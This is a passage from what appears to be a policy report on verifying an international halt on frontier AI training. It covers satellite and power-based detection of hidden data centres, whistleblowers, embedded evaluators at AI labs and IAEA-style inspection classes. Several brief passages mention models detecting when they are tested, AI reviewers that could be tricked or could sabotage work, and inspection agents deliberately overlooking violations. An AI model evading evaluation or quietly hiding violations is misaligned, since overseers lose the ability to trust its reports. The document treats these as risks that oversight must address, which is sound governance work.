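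Aerial photographs are sharper than satellite images. The Federation's report describes how xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. Local residents complained, and xAI began removing the extra turbines. However, the location of Colossus was already known, and a state that wanted to hide a site could refuse to let the aeroplane in. Satellites do not need permission, and Epoch AI has used them to estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest American site.

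Images taken during construction are especially useful because they can show a building's planned interior layout. A party that builds a secret site after the search begins therefore runs a greater risk of being found than one that uses an existing building. Chips could also be in an undeclared part of a declared site. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check the design of data centres, as they do for nuclear facilities, to make sure there are no hidden rooms.

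Other signals help narrow the list of suspects. Scher and Thiergart note that infrared images may pick out working data centres because their temperature may stay within a narrow range all day. Electricity records can show a similarly steady demand for power. At 10 MW, there are fairly few plausible alternatives to an undeclared AI data centre, including cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and several hundred to more than a thousand ordinary data centres worldwide. A 0.1 MW site would be one of millions of commercial customers in the United States alone. Screening a million such customers with a false-alarm rate of just 0.1% would leave investigators with 1,000 innocent sites to visit.

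Koopmanschap and Barten argue that satellite images and power records work better together, since a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. But all these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a party does hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten think the coalition cannot rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They call this range very uncertain. No published test has tried to find a large AI site that its owner was hiding.

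### What a hidden site could train

The danger from a hidden site depends on how long it would need to complete a banned run. A secret site would probably be less efficient than the best open ones, so the table assumes that it achieves 40% of an H100's full 10^15 operations a second, rather than the 50% used for earlier estimates. The time needed is then

training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 0.4 × 10^15) seconds.

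| Hidden H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Suppose a coalition wants to find any site that could complete a banned run within a year. For a ban at 10^27 FLOP, it has to find sites with about 80,000 chips. Each would need about 80 MW, so satellites have a good chance of finding them unless the party conceals them well. For a ban at 10^25 FLOP, it has to find sites with 800 chips, and at 10^24 FLOP, just 80. Satellites and power records are close to useless at that scale.

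On these figures, searching for buildings can support a ban set at about 10^26 FLOP or higher if parties make no special effort to hide. Against a party that hides a site well, even a ban at 10^27 is not entirely safe, because 100,000 chips could reach that total in ten months. A coalition may still have good reasons to set a lower limit, and inspectors could enforce it at declared sites. But for undeclared runs that exceed the limit and are too small for a search to prevent, the coalition would rely on chip records, informants and the party's own restraint.

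Two of the proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison also cap how fast a cluster can compute, at 10^19 and 10^20 operations a second, or about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at full speed. Such a cap suits a search because inspectors who find an oversized cluster do not have to prove what it was training.

As algorithms improve, a coalition has to find smaller sites. At the threefold yearly improvement cited earlier, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take 10^26 in about two years and 10^25 in about four. The number of chips needed to train it within a year would fall from 80,000 to 8,000 and then to 800. Satellites can find the site needed today but probably could not find the one needed in four years, even if the coalition lowered its legal limit to keep pace.

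Better chips have a similar effect, because they do more computing with the same power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts one data centre in Nebraska at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW in 2026, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028. At those ratios, a 10 MW site would grow from about 8,400 H100-equivalents to 23,000 without drawing more power. If a coalition tracked all new chips, a cheating party would have only old ones, which is another reason to start tracking early.

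Restricting research into algorithms would slow the decline, but secret research is even harder to find than secret training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an analysis of the innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half of them. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. Researchers need more computing power to confirm that an idea works at large scale, and many ideas that do well in small experiments fail this test. Even so, a coalition looking for a secret research project would mostly have to look for the people involved.

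### Ask the people who would know

A secret project needs people to design training runs, install chips and keep a site running, and any of them could report it. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined a random sample of 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. At least 90% were insiders, and about four-fifths of these were mid-level employees or executives. At least 87% seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and four received death threats.

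The sample includes only people who succeeded in reporting something and became well known for it, so it cannot show how often insiders stay silent. Nearly three-quarters of the cases were American. A fifth came from intelligence work, so secrecy and vetting do not always prevent disclosure. But staff on a secret Chinese project, or an American one during a national emergency, may not come forward as readily.

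Beri and Baker recommend paying informants 10% to 30% of any penalty that results from their report, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does. Wasil and colleagues give the example of Merrill Lynch, which paid $415 million to settle a case over its misuse of customers' money, and three whistleblowers received $83 million. Such rewards could work well against a firm that trains in secret. If a government is cheating, there may be no penalty to share, so a coalition would have to promise rewards from its own funds.

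Protecting informants probably matters more than paying them. Fear of retaliation discouraged people in more than 40% of Beri and Baker's cases, while rewards played a part in 27%, although they were rarely available. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests guaranteeing asylum to informants and their families. Without it, someone who exposed a state's secret project could expect much worse than losing their job.

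Informants also have to know whom to tell. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported the problem inside their own organisation, which in a secret project would alert the people running it. Reports may also come too late. At least two-thirds of the sample made a first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but 10,000 hidden chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in a month. Beri and Baker recommend that a whistleblower office advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation, which might shorten the delay.

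A determined party could stop its staff from contacting the coalition. Wasil and colleagues therefore propose regular face-to-face interviews with employees. If everyone has to attend, meeting an inspector does not mark anyone as an informant. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent by giving inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. That would reassure the government, but it would defeat the purpose of the interview if the government was the one cheating. Polygraph tests are a poor substitute for candid answers. The CIA and the National Security Agency require them for their staff, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

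A coalition can also track where leading researchers work, which is feasible because so few people have the skills to advance frontier AI. If several specialists in large training runs left their jobs and nobody could say where they had gone, investigators would have reason to look more closely. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include this kind of monitoring, and both come from MIRI. The others probably leave it out partly because it means watching many people who have done nothing wrong.

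All these methods will become less useful as AI does more of the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicts that AI systems will do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project could then manage with far fewer people, and its AI systems would be easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers. A coalition that relies on informants has a strong reason to start before that happens.

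### Use intelligence to decide where to look

National intelligence agencies can watch known laboratories and follow payments for chips or staff, but a secret project may involve an organisation they have never heard of. The closest precedent is the search for hidden weapons programmes. Hidden AI research appears harder to find than those programmes because it needs relatively few chips and leaves little other physical trace.

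An agreement can make this work easier. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 allowed each side to monitor the other with its own satellites and sensors, and prohibited interference with them. A halt agreement could include the same rule. It should also encourage states to share what they find, though they may resist because evidence can reveal its source. The accused party may say that a rival invented the evidence.

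Intelligence is most useful to a coalition when it leads inspectors to a place they can examine. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power, so a coalition should not assume that governments will demand such inspections just because a treaty allows them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could issue search warrants. A routine legal process might be easier to start than one government publicly accusing another.

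Researchers disagree about how likely all these methods together are to find a secret project. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers projects that spread their training across many places, and concludes that a combination of methods would make them highly unlikely to stay secret. Splitting up a project creates more chances of discovery. If each of 20 small sites has a 5% chance of discovery, and the chances are independent, the coalition has a 64% chance of finding at least one. But the chances may not be independent, because one government could use the same precautions at every site. MIRI's conclusion also does not cover a single well-hidden site, which needs fewer people and connections than a distributed project. For such a site, Koopmanschap and Barten's caution seems more reasonable, at least until somebody tests the methods against a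 party that is really trying to hide.

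## Give inspectors access to AI companies

Inspectors know where the declared laboratories are and can count their chips, but some of the work a halt would restrict uses so little computing, or looks so much like permitted work, that only someone inside the company could recognise it.

### Work that a chip count does not reveal

Post-training may use too little computing power for a chip count to reveal it. An inspector inside the company can compare a model's test results before and after post-training, and read the training data to see which skills the developer was trying to improve. The test results are only a rough guide, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* therefore treats an unexplained gain as a reason to investigate rather than proof of a violation.

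Tests of a finished model also come late. Apollo Research, which checks AI models for signs that they are working against their developers, says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the trouble began much earlier in development. A banned training run is likewise over by the time there is a finished model to test.

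Algorithm research is even harder to detect from outside, because researchers can test many useful ideas with only a handful of chips. But they need a record of what they have tried, and in a known laboratory that record is in code, experiment logs and messages.

AI systems that do AI research are especially hard to monitor by counting chips, because the same chips can run the same model for customers one hour and for the company's own research the next. Insiders can tell the difference. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes a November analysis in which METR, a Californian nonprofit that assesses AI models and their risks, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had given METR test scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. But the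 company redacted much of the report, so outsiders can't fully check the finding.

### Whole-lab inspection

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, August 2026) describes whole-lab inspection, the most ambitious plan for giving inspectors access to AI companies. The plan is meant for a slowdown, but inspectors would need much the same access to enforce a halt.

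American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could examine the hardware, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. In effect, they would see what a company's head of security sees, but they could not change anything or operate the company's systems.

AI Frontiers expects inspectors' access to be quick to arrange. Most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments, so a company would mainly have to let inspectors read them. AI agents could search the records and pass anything suspicious to a person. Inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most computing and check whether they were research into better AI. They could also limit how long AI agents work unattended and stop the agents from launching training runs. If post-training increased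 a model's capabilities too much, inspectors could block its release or forbid that kind of training, while still permitting work on safety or medicine.

A country could start with its own inspectors, who might well catch a company deceiving its government. But they would be useless if the government had ordered the cheating, so the plan also needs foreign inspectors.

The article's claim that spotting banned runs and research may be "largely trivial" for people on the inside seems too optimistic. The inspectors would be reading systems that the company operates, and a company that wanted to cheat could keep some of its work off them. A government could also move a few dozen researchers to another building to do banned work while the inspected laboratory followed the rules. Inspectors would therefore have to compare the logs with independent evidence, such as the power readings described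 earlier, and ask where missing staff had gone. If the company supplied the AI agents that searched its records, somebody would also have to make sure the agents did not deliberately overlook violations. AI Frontiers allows for trusted outside agents instead.

### How to police banned research in a known laboratory

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* covers the research in more detail. It lists 28 verification methods for use under an agreement like MIRI's, 12 of them for organisations that inspectors already know about.

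The paper's first choice among the 12 is automated code review. An AI system would read all of a company's code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents, and report only what bears on compliance, such as a new training algorithm. Human inspectors would not need to see the rest. But the inspectors would have to be sure that the review covered everything every time, that nobody could trick the reviewing system, and that the system was not sabotaging the work itself.

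Full-time auditors could also work at AI companies, following the model of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors could oversee monitoring software on researchers' work devices. Researchers can evade this by using other devices, so where evasion seems likely, the paper suggests secure workplaces that ban personal devices.

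The agreement could also require companies to register research plans before starting. This would mainly help prevent accidental violations, since it is hard to predict where research will lead. It would also make excuses harder to sustain, because running an unregistered project would itself be a serious violation.

A much cheaper method is to have five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no banned research is under way. According to the paper, this would probably fail against a highly competent cheat. It might still be worth doing, because several people would be personally responsible for any lie, and any of them could decide to stop lying.

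To catch AI systems doing banned research, a company could screen everything its models read and write. Many companies already do this for other forbidden uses, so adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to outsiders that the screening covers nearly every chip would be much harder, but that coverage would be necessary because running a model takes relatively few chips.

The paper also estimates that a criminal ban would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, a figure it calls speculative. If that is even roughly right, the law would stop most frontier research at companies that generally obey it. But it would not stop a project run by the government that enforces the ban.

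### Embedded evaluators so far

The closest proposal to whole-lab inspection is Amodei's September plan to give outside assessors employee-like access. These "embedded evaluators", as he calls them, would report incidents, help assess how models are trained and check whether companies keep their safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei made them one of his principles for legislation in his November sequel but still regarded a pause as infeasible and undesirable. His evaluators would therefore support pacing, and policing a halt would be a new job for them.

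Anthropic gave METR, an outside evaluator, access in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover.

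OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access on 12 September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

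| | Whole-lab inspection | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposal | Under way since October 2026 | Agreed in November 2026 |
| Who chooses the inspectors | The United States and China | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Internal messages | Yes, read-only | Roughly the access that risk assessment teams have | No access to Slack |
| Talking to staff | Inspectors may question them | Company encourages staff to share | Mostly staff whom OpenAI has approved |
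| What the company may withhold | The proposal names nothing | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | For Apollo, material that is sensitive or impractical to share |

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge. Judging by the published terms, he is right. However, OpenAI did agree not to withhold data from Apollo merely because it was unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

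Either arrangement could help to verify a halt, but each misses something a halt would need checked. METR's team at Anthropic would probably notice a large forbidden training run, but it is not allowed to see a model's architecture, meaning its basic design. A ban on algorithm research would aim to prevent new architectures, as the transformer once was. At OpenAI, METR will focus on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for success, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That access is well suited to checking the size of a declared run, but an assessor who can examine only agreed models on agreed dates would have little chance of finding an undeclared one.

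The evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company. A coalition would do well to adopt that rule, because without it an evaluator that reported a violation could lose far more than the evaluation contract.

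Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that a developer make a specific safety claim, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify. This method would carry over well to a halt, where the claim might be that no training run since a certain date had exceeded 10^24 FLOP. The evaluators would need enough access to disprove the claim if it were false, and that is a better test of their access terms than whether the access is called "employee-like".

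### Whether states would accept the loss of secrecy

Supporters of whole-lab inspection say it could start now. Sceptics reply that no state will open its best laboratories to a rival until tools can prove compliance without revealing anything else, and those tools are not yet reliable against a government trying to defeat them.

AI Frontiers answers that the secrets are leaking anyway. Researchers change jobs, publish papers and post breakthroughs on the company Slack. A rival state can bribe or coerce insiders, break into networks or plant spyware in hardware before delivery. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also doubts that corporate security would withstand a well-resourced state. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that American companies were about six months ahead of Chinese ones. If they still are, even complete openness could give away only about six months of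 progress, plus any military secrets the laboratories hold. If a halt lasted for decades, methods for training better models would be of little use to anyone who kept to it.

The sceptics' best argument is that inspection could help parties who break the halt. A spy gets fragments, possibly out of date, whereas an inspector could read the whole record, including the failed experiments, and ask the researchers to explain it. Suppose an inspector took home a method that cut the computing needed for training to a third. A secret site would then need about 270 chips instead of 800, which would make it harder to find. Inspection would therefore make cheating easier elsewhere, even though it would catch some cheating in known laboratories.

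Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has already made a version of this argument. He defended the redactions in METR's November report partly because the details could show others how to go faster, ETV Bharat reports. According to NDTV, Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Both companies were negotiating with friendly organisations. If Anthropic will not show its architecture to a nonprofit from its own state, it is hard to imagine the US government letting the company show it to Chinese officials.

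AI Frontiers responds by citing the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads on each other's bases for more than two decades. This precedent supports mutual inspection in general but is weaker on secrecy. Inspectors can count warheads without learning how to build one, but reading a laboratory's code and work logs could teach a rival exactly how to build its model.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Supporters are right that inspection needs no new invention, and sceptics are probably right that neither government would accept it today. The United States would have more reason to refuse while it was ahead. A serious scare could change that, because a government that thought it might lose control of AI would care less about a six-month lead.

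Evidence could resolve some of the disagreement. The most useful evidence would be about how much rivals have already stolen. Intelligence agencies may have a fair idea but are unlikely to publish it. A trial could provide some of the other evidence. Companies in two allied countries could each have a few employees secretly set up a mock banned project, then admit each other's inspectors. The organisers would record whether the inspectors found the project and how much of the host's secret methods they could write down afterwards. Repeating the trial with automated code review would show how much secrecy the review preserved and how many violations it missed.

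Researchers from the US and China are at least discussing the options together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) treat verification by oversight, technical proof and infrastructure as complementary, and say that all three need further research and testing. That seems a sensible way out of the dispute. Inspectors could start with records that reveal little and see more as the tools improve.

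Another joint effort has less to do with inspection than its publicity suggests. In September, The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reported that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University had recommended a military hotline, human control over serious cyberattacks, and red lines around nuclear command systems. The headline could suggest an AI inspectorate because "safeguards" in the nuclear field means inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The recommendations appear to come from Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, which concerns acceptable uses of AI in national security. Neither government has publicly endorsed them. They are not evidence that experts on both sides want an inspection agency, let alone that their governments do.

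### Who should employ the inspectors

Arms control offers several models for who carries out inspections. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari distinguish between states that inspect each other, a new organisation that a treaty creates, and an existing organisation that takes on the job. They used a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

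Treaties between two states relied on mutual inspection 95% of the time. Under one of them, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Treaties among many states used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, about ten times the rate for two-state treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favor using an institution when many states are involved because hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate and a state finds it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

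They recommend a new, purpose-built organisation for a multilateral AI treaty. The figures partly support this, although even among multilateral treaties, institutional inspectors were in the minority. The figures also cover only how states designed inspections, not which design caught more cheats. A halt that began with the United States and China would fit the two-state pattern at first. As more countries joined, a common inspectorate would become more useful, but the two powers would probably insist on keeping their own inspectors.

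Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore want continuous monitoring to come first, with visits when something looks wrong. All 10 rules against interfering with another state's surveillance, and all 7 bans on concealment, came from treaties between two states. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think similar rules would help in an AI agreement among more than two states, although including them would be new.

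Staffing may be difficult. Inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. But a coalition could afford to compete, since 200 inspectors at $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, about the price of 6,700 H100s. A halt would also end much of the work that pays those salaries, so good candidates might be easier to find. Keeping inspectors independent could be harder than paying them, because many would have worked for the companies they inspect or hope to work for them later.

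Inspecting AI companies also takes more judgment than most arms inspection. Sarin has no civilian use, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. They add that AI changes every 6 to 24 months, so the inspectors' instructions would need constant revision. A successful halt would presumably slow those changes.

### Refusals, notice and challenge inspections

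A party needs some right to reject individual inspectors, since one of them could be a spy, but it should not be able to use that right to delay an inspection. The agreement could require the inspectorate to keep approved substitutes ready, and limit how many inspectors a party could reject each year.

Inspectors are less likely to discover a secret project if the company chooses which employees they meet. Suppose 30 of a company's 3,000 employees are working on one. If inspectors interview 150 employees at random, they have about a 79% chance of meeting at least one of the 30. If the company picks the 150, it could leave out all 30. Apollo's arrangement, in which OpenAI selects the staff and Apollo may suggest names, would therefore be a poor model for a halt.

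Research is easier than chips to hide before an inspection. A party needs time and trucks to move thousands of chips, so a surprise visit within a day or two could still catch it, but someone can delete code in seconds. Resident inspectors help because there is no visit to announce. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's code. The company could regularly deposit a digital fingerprint of its files. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the files' contents, but it would no longer match if anyone altered them, so inspectors who later asked for the files could tell whether they were getting the originals. The ledger would not help with files that the company had never entered.

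The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states demand short-notice inspections, called challenge inspections, but no state ever has. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states tend not to use formal challenges when a great power backs the suspect. In a halt, the main suspects would be great powers themselves. The researchers therefore propose automatic triggers, so that unusual computing activity would start an inspection without any government having to make an accusation.

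Triggered inspections are a good idea if the triggers are reliable. The single-chip power detector described earlier raised a false alarm about every 8.8 hours, so inspecting after every alarm would mean nearly three inspections a day for one chip. A practical trigger would have to wait for repeated alarms or another kind of evidence. The two governments would also have to agree on the trigger before either knew which of them it would embarrass.

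### Protect staff who speak to inspectors

Inspectors will miss a lot if employees are afraid to talk to them. Employees have some reason to be afraid, since most of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered retaliation.

A halt agreement could reduce that fear by stating in advance what staff may tell inspectors, so that a company could not call those disclosures leaks. An outside panel could also require a company to prove that it had another reason before dismissing someone who had spoken to inspectors.

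Inspectors also have to be able to talk to employees privately. METR asked AI developers in October to allow private staff interviews, NDTV reports. Under Apollo's terms at OpenAI, assessors approached by an employee who is not on the approved list have to bring in the company before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio. That might be acceptable in a safety assessment, but in a halt, a cheating company would learn which of its employees was about to report it.

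## Sort parties into inspection classes and revise them as records build up

A coalition has limited inspection time to divide among parties, so it assigns each one an inspection class, which is a level of inspection based on the evidence about that party. Ideally, the classes would let honest parties earn lighter inspection without letting patient cheats earn it too. The closest precedent comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Since 2001, it has inspected some states more lightly than others.

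### How states earn lighter nuclear inspections

Most states without nuclear weapons have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which they declare their nuclear material and the IAEA checks the declaration. Revelations of undeclared nuclear work in Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s showed that these checks were not enough, so the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which states can choose to sign. Signatories report on more of their activities, including research and uranium mining, and let inspectors into more places. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, inspectors can enter a location within 24 hours, and sometimes with two hours' notice.

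This access lets the agency look for omissions as well as errors. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024), the agency draws what it calls the broader conclusion if it finds no sign that a state has diverted declared material, misused a declared facility or hidden anything. Reaching that conclusion usually takes several years of heavier scrutiny.

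The state can then move to integrated safeguards, under which the agency relaxes checks that are less urgent given what else it knows about the state. The standard example is spent fuel from power reactors, which contains plutonium that a state cannot use in a bomb without a reprocessing plant to extract it. Once the agency is confident that a state has no hidden reprocessing plant, it can check for missing spent fuel once a year instead of every three months.

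The table shows what the agency concluded about the 190 states it inspected for 2024, using the breakdown in Nuclear Engineering International.

| Agreement in force | What the IAEA concluded for 2024 | States |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | All nuclear material is in peaceful use | 75 |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | Declared material is in peaceful use; the search for undeclared material continues | 61 |
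| Comprehensive agreement only | Declared material is in peaceful use | 31 |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated exemption for states with little material | Nothing | 15 |
| Agreements on particular items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | Those items are in peaceful use | 3 |
| Voluntary offers by the five recognised nuclear-weapon states | Material in selected facilities is in peaceful use or has properly left safeguards | 5 |

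One of the 15 states with the outdated exemption also had an Additional Protocol, so 75 of 137 eligible states, or 55%, received the broader conclusion. Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA, counts 71 of the 75 as under integrated safeguards. The 2025 figures are almost the same. In a June statement to the IAEA's board, the EU (2026) reported 75 states with the broader conclusion and 63 still under evaluation.

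States now rarely move up. The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 74 states in 2022 and 75 by 2025, with Morocco receiving it for the first time in 2024. Cooley and Moran explain in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards* that some states with the Additional Protocol have not qualified because the agency found serious deficiencies in their cooperation. A coalition should probably expect the same pattern, with easy cases moving up early and difficult ones remaining in their class for years.

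The agency draws new conclusions every year. The United Arab Emirates has received the broader conclusion four years running, according to Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* Ukraine did not receive it for 2025 because, the EU says, conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some of its declared material. The agency found nothing in Ukraine to suggest a weapons risk. A state's class therefore depends on what inspectors can establish, which is a better basis than a judgment of its character.

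The precedent has a large gap for anyone planning a halt, because the agency has never had to decide whether the United States or China had earned lighter treatment. Both are nuclear-weapon states, and the agency checks only selected facilities that they have offered for inspection.

### How much inspection the lighter regime saves

A regression published in 2024 estimated the saving by comparing the agency's total inspection days with the number of states under integrated safeguards in each year from 1980 to 2022. The full model also controlled for the amount of nuclear material, the number and type of facilities, the number of Additional Protocols, remote monitoring, voluntary funding and the passage of time. Each additional state under integrated safeguards was associated with about 176 fewer inspection days a year.

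A saving of 176 days per state is too large to take literally. The IAEA spent 14,302 days in the field in 2023, or about 75 for each state it inspected, and many of those states have hardly any nuclear material. Days in the field are not quite the same as inspection days, but they are close enough for a rough test. In 2022, 69 states were under integrated safeguards, so the total saving would have been about 12,100 days. The agency spent 14,066 days in the field that year, so it would have needed nearly twice as many without the lighter regime. A 2004 estimate of the total saving was about 5% of inspection days, or roughly 700 days at the 2022 level.

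The regression may not have separated the effects of integrated safeguards and Additional Protocols well, because both spread during the same years. It estimated that each new protocol added inspection days and that each move to integrated safeguards removed a similar number. With at most 43 years of data, it is hard to tell how much of either effect is real. The model also linked remote monitoring to more inspection days, although the agency estimated that it saved about 277 days in 2010.

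A second version of the analysis counted inspections instead of days. Integrated safeguards showed no significant effect in the full model. They were associated with about 9.5 fewer inspections a year for each state only in a reduced model that left out nuclear material, facilities and protocols, and that model explained little of the variation from year to year.

Lighter inspection probably saves some effort, since checking spent fuel once a year takes fewer visits than checking it four times. But nobody has a reliable figure for how much effort it saves. A coalition should plan for several years of extra work before it saves any. It should not sign up more parties than it can inspect on the assumption that most will soon need less attention.

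### How the agency decides where to concentrate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) once planned inspections mainly by type of facility, so similar reactors got similar treatment whatever state they were in. Under its state-level concept, it now plans for each state as a whole. By the end of 2019, it had such plans for 131 states, which held 97% of the safeguarded nuclear material in states with comprehensive safeguards agreements (IAEA, 2020).

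Cooley and Moran list the six factors that the agency may consider:

- the state's safeguards agreement and the latest conclusion about it
- its nuclear industry and technical abilities
- the competence of its own system for keeping track of nuclear material
- whether measures such as unannounced visits and remote data transmission are workable there
- how well it cooperates with inspectors
- the agency's experience of inspecting it

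The list does not include a state's form of government or its alliances. Cooley and Moran stress that the factors are for planning inspections, not for grading states. They looked for a meaningful way to score the factors numerically and decided that none existed, although some elements can have performance indicators.

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how planners use these factors to plan inspections. They work out every route by which the state could obtain material for a bomb, such as diverting fuel from a reactor or building a secret enrichment plant, and estimate how long each would take. Two years or less counts as near term, and five years or more as long term. Short routes and those that use the most sensitive material get higher detection goals. They then set a target for detecting each step and choose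 inspections that meet the targets, combining them where they can.

Critics of the state-level concept say it permits political bias, because officials who are free to treat states differently could go easy on the friends of powerful members and hard on their enemies. Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, recalls that the agency's 2013 report on the concept met a "decidedly vitriolic response". Some governments even disputed the agency's authority to look for undeclared material at all. An argument about unequal inspection could similarly damage a halt if a party used it to challenge searches for hidden chips.

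The agency has since narrowed its officials' discretion. Experts from 13 countries, including the United States and Russia, and from the European Commission helped define a model secret facility with standard processing times, so planners do not make a new estimate for each state. Several levels of managers review each plan. The IAEA says this lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination". The new method has barely changed the overall number of field activities.

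These improvements do not fully answer the charge of bias. By mid-2025 the agency had applied the new method to 45 states, all of which already had the broader conclusion. It was still adapting the method for states without that conclusion, where accusations of bias are most likely. The agency also uses the broader conclusion in the plan, so any bias in reaching it would affect the inspections.

A coalition could use the same kind of analysis for a halt. At the speeds assumed earlier for hidden sites, about 400 H100s can reach 10^25 FLOP in two years, so almost any party with a modern data centre would count as near term on the IAEA's scale. A useful scale for a halt would run from days to months, and how often inspectors visited would depend heavily on how many chips a party had. A country with 50 chips can do little harm, so the coalition could inspect it lightly without having to decide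 whether to trust it.

### What to sort the parties by

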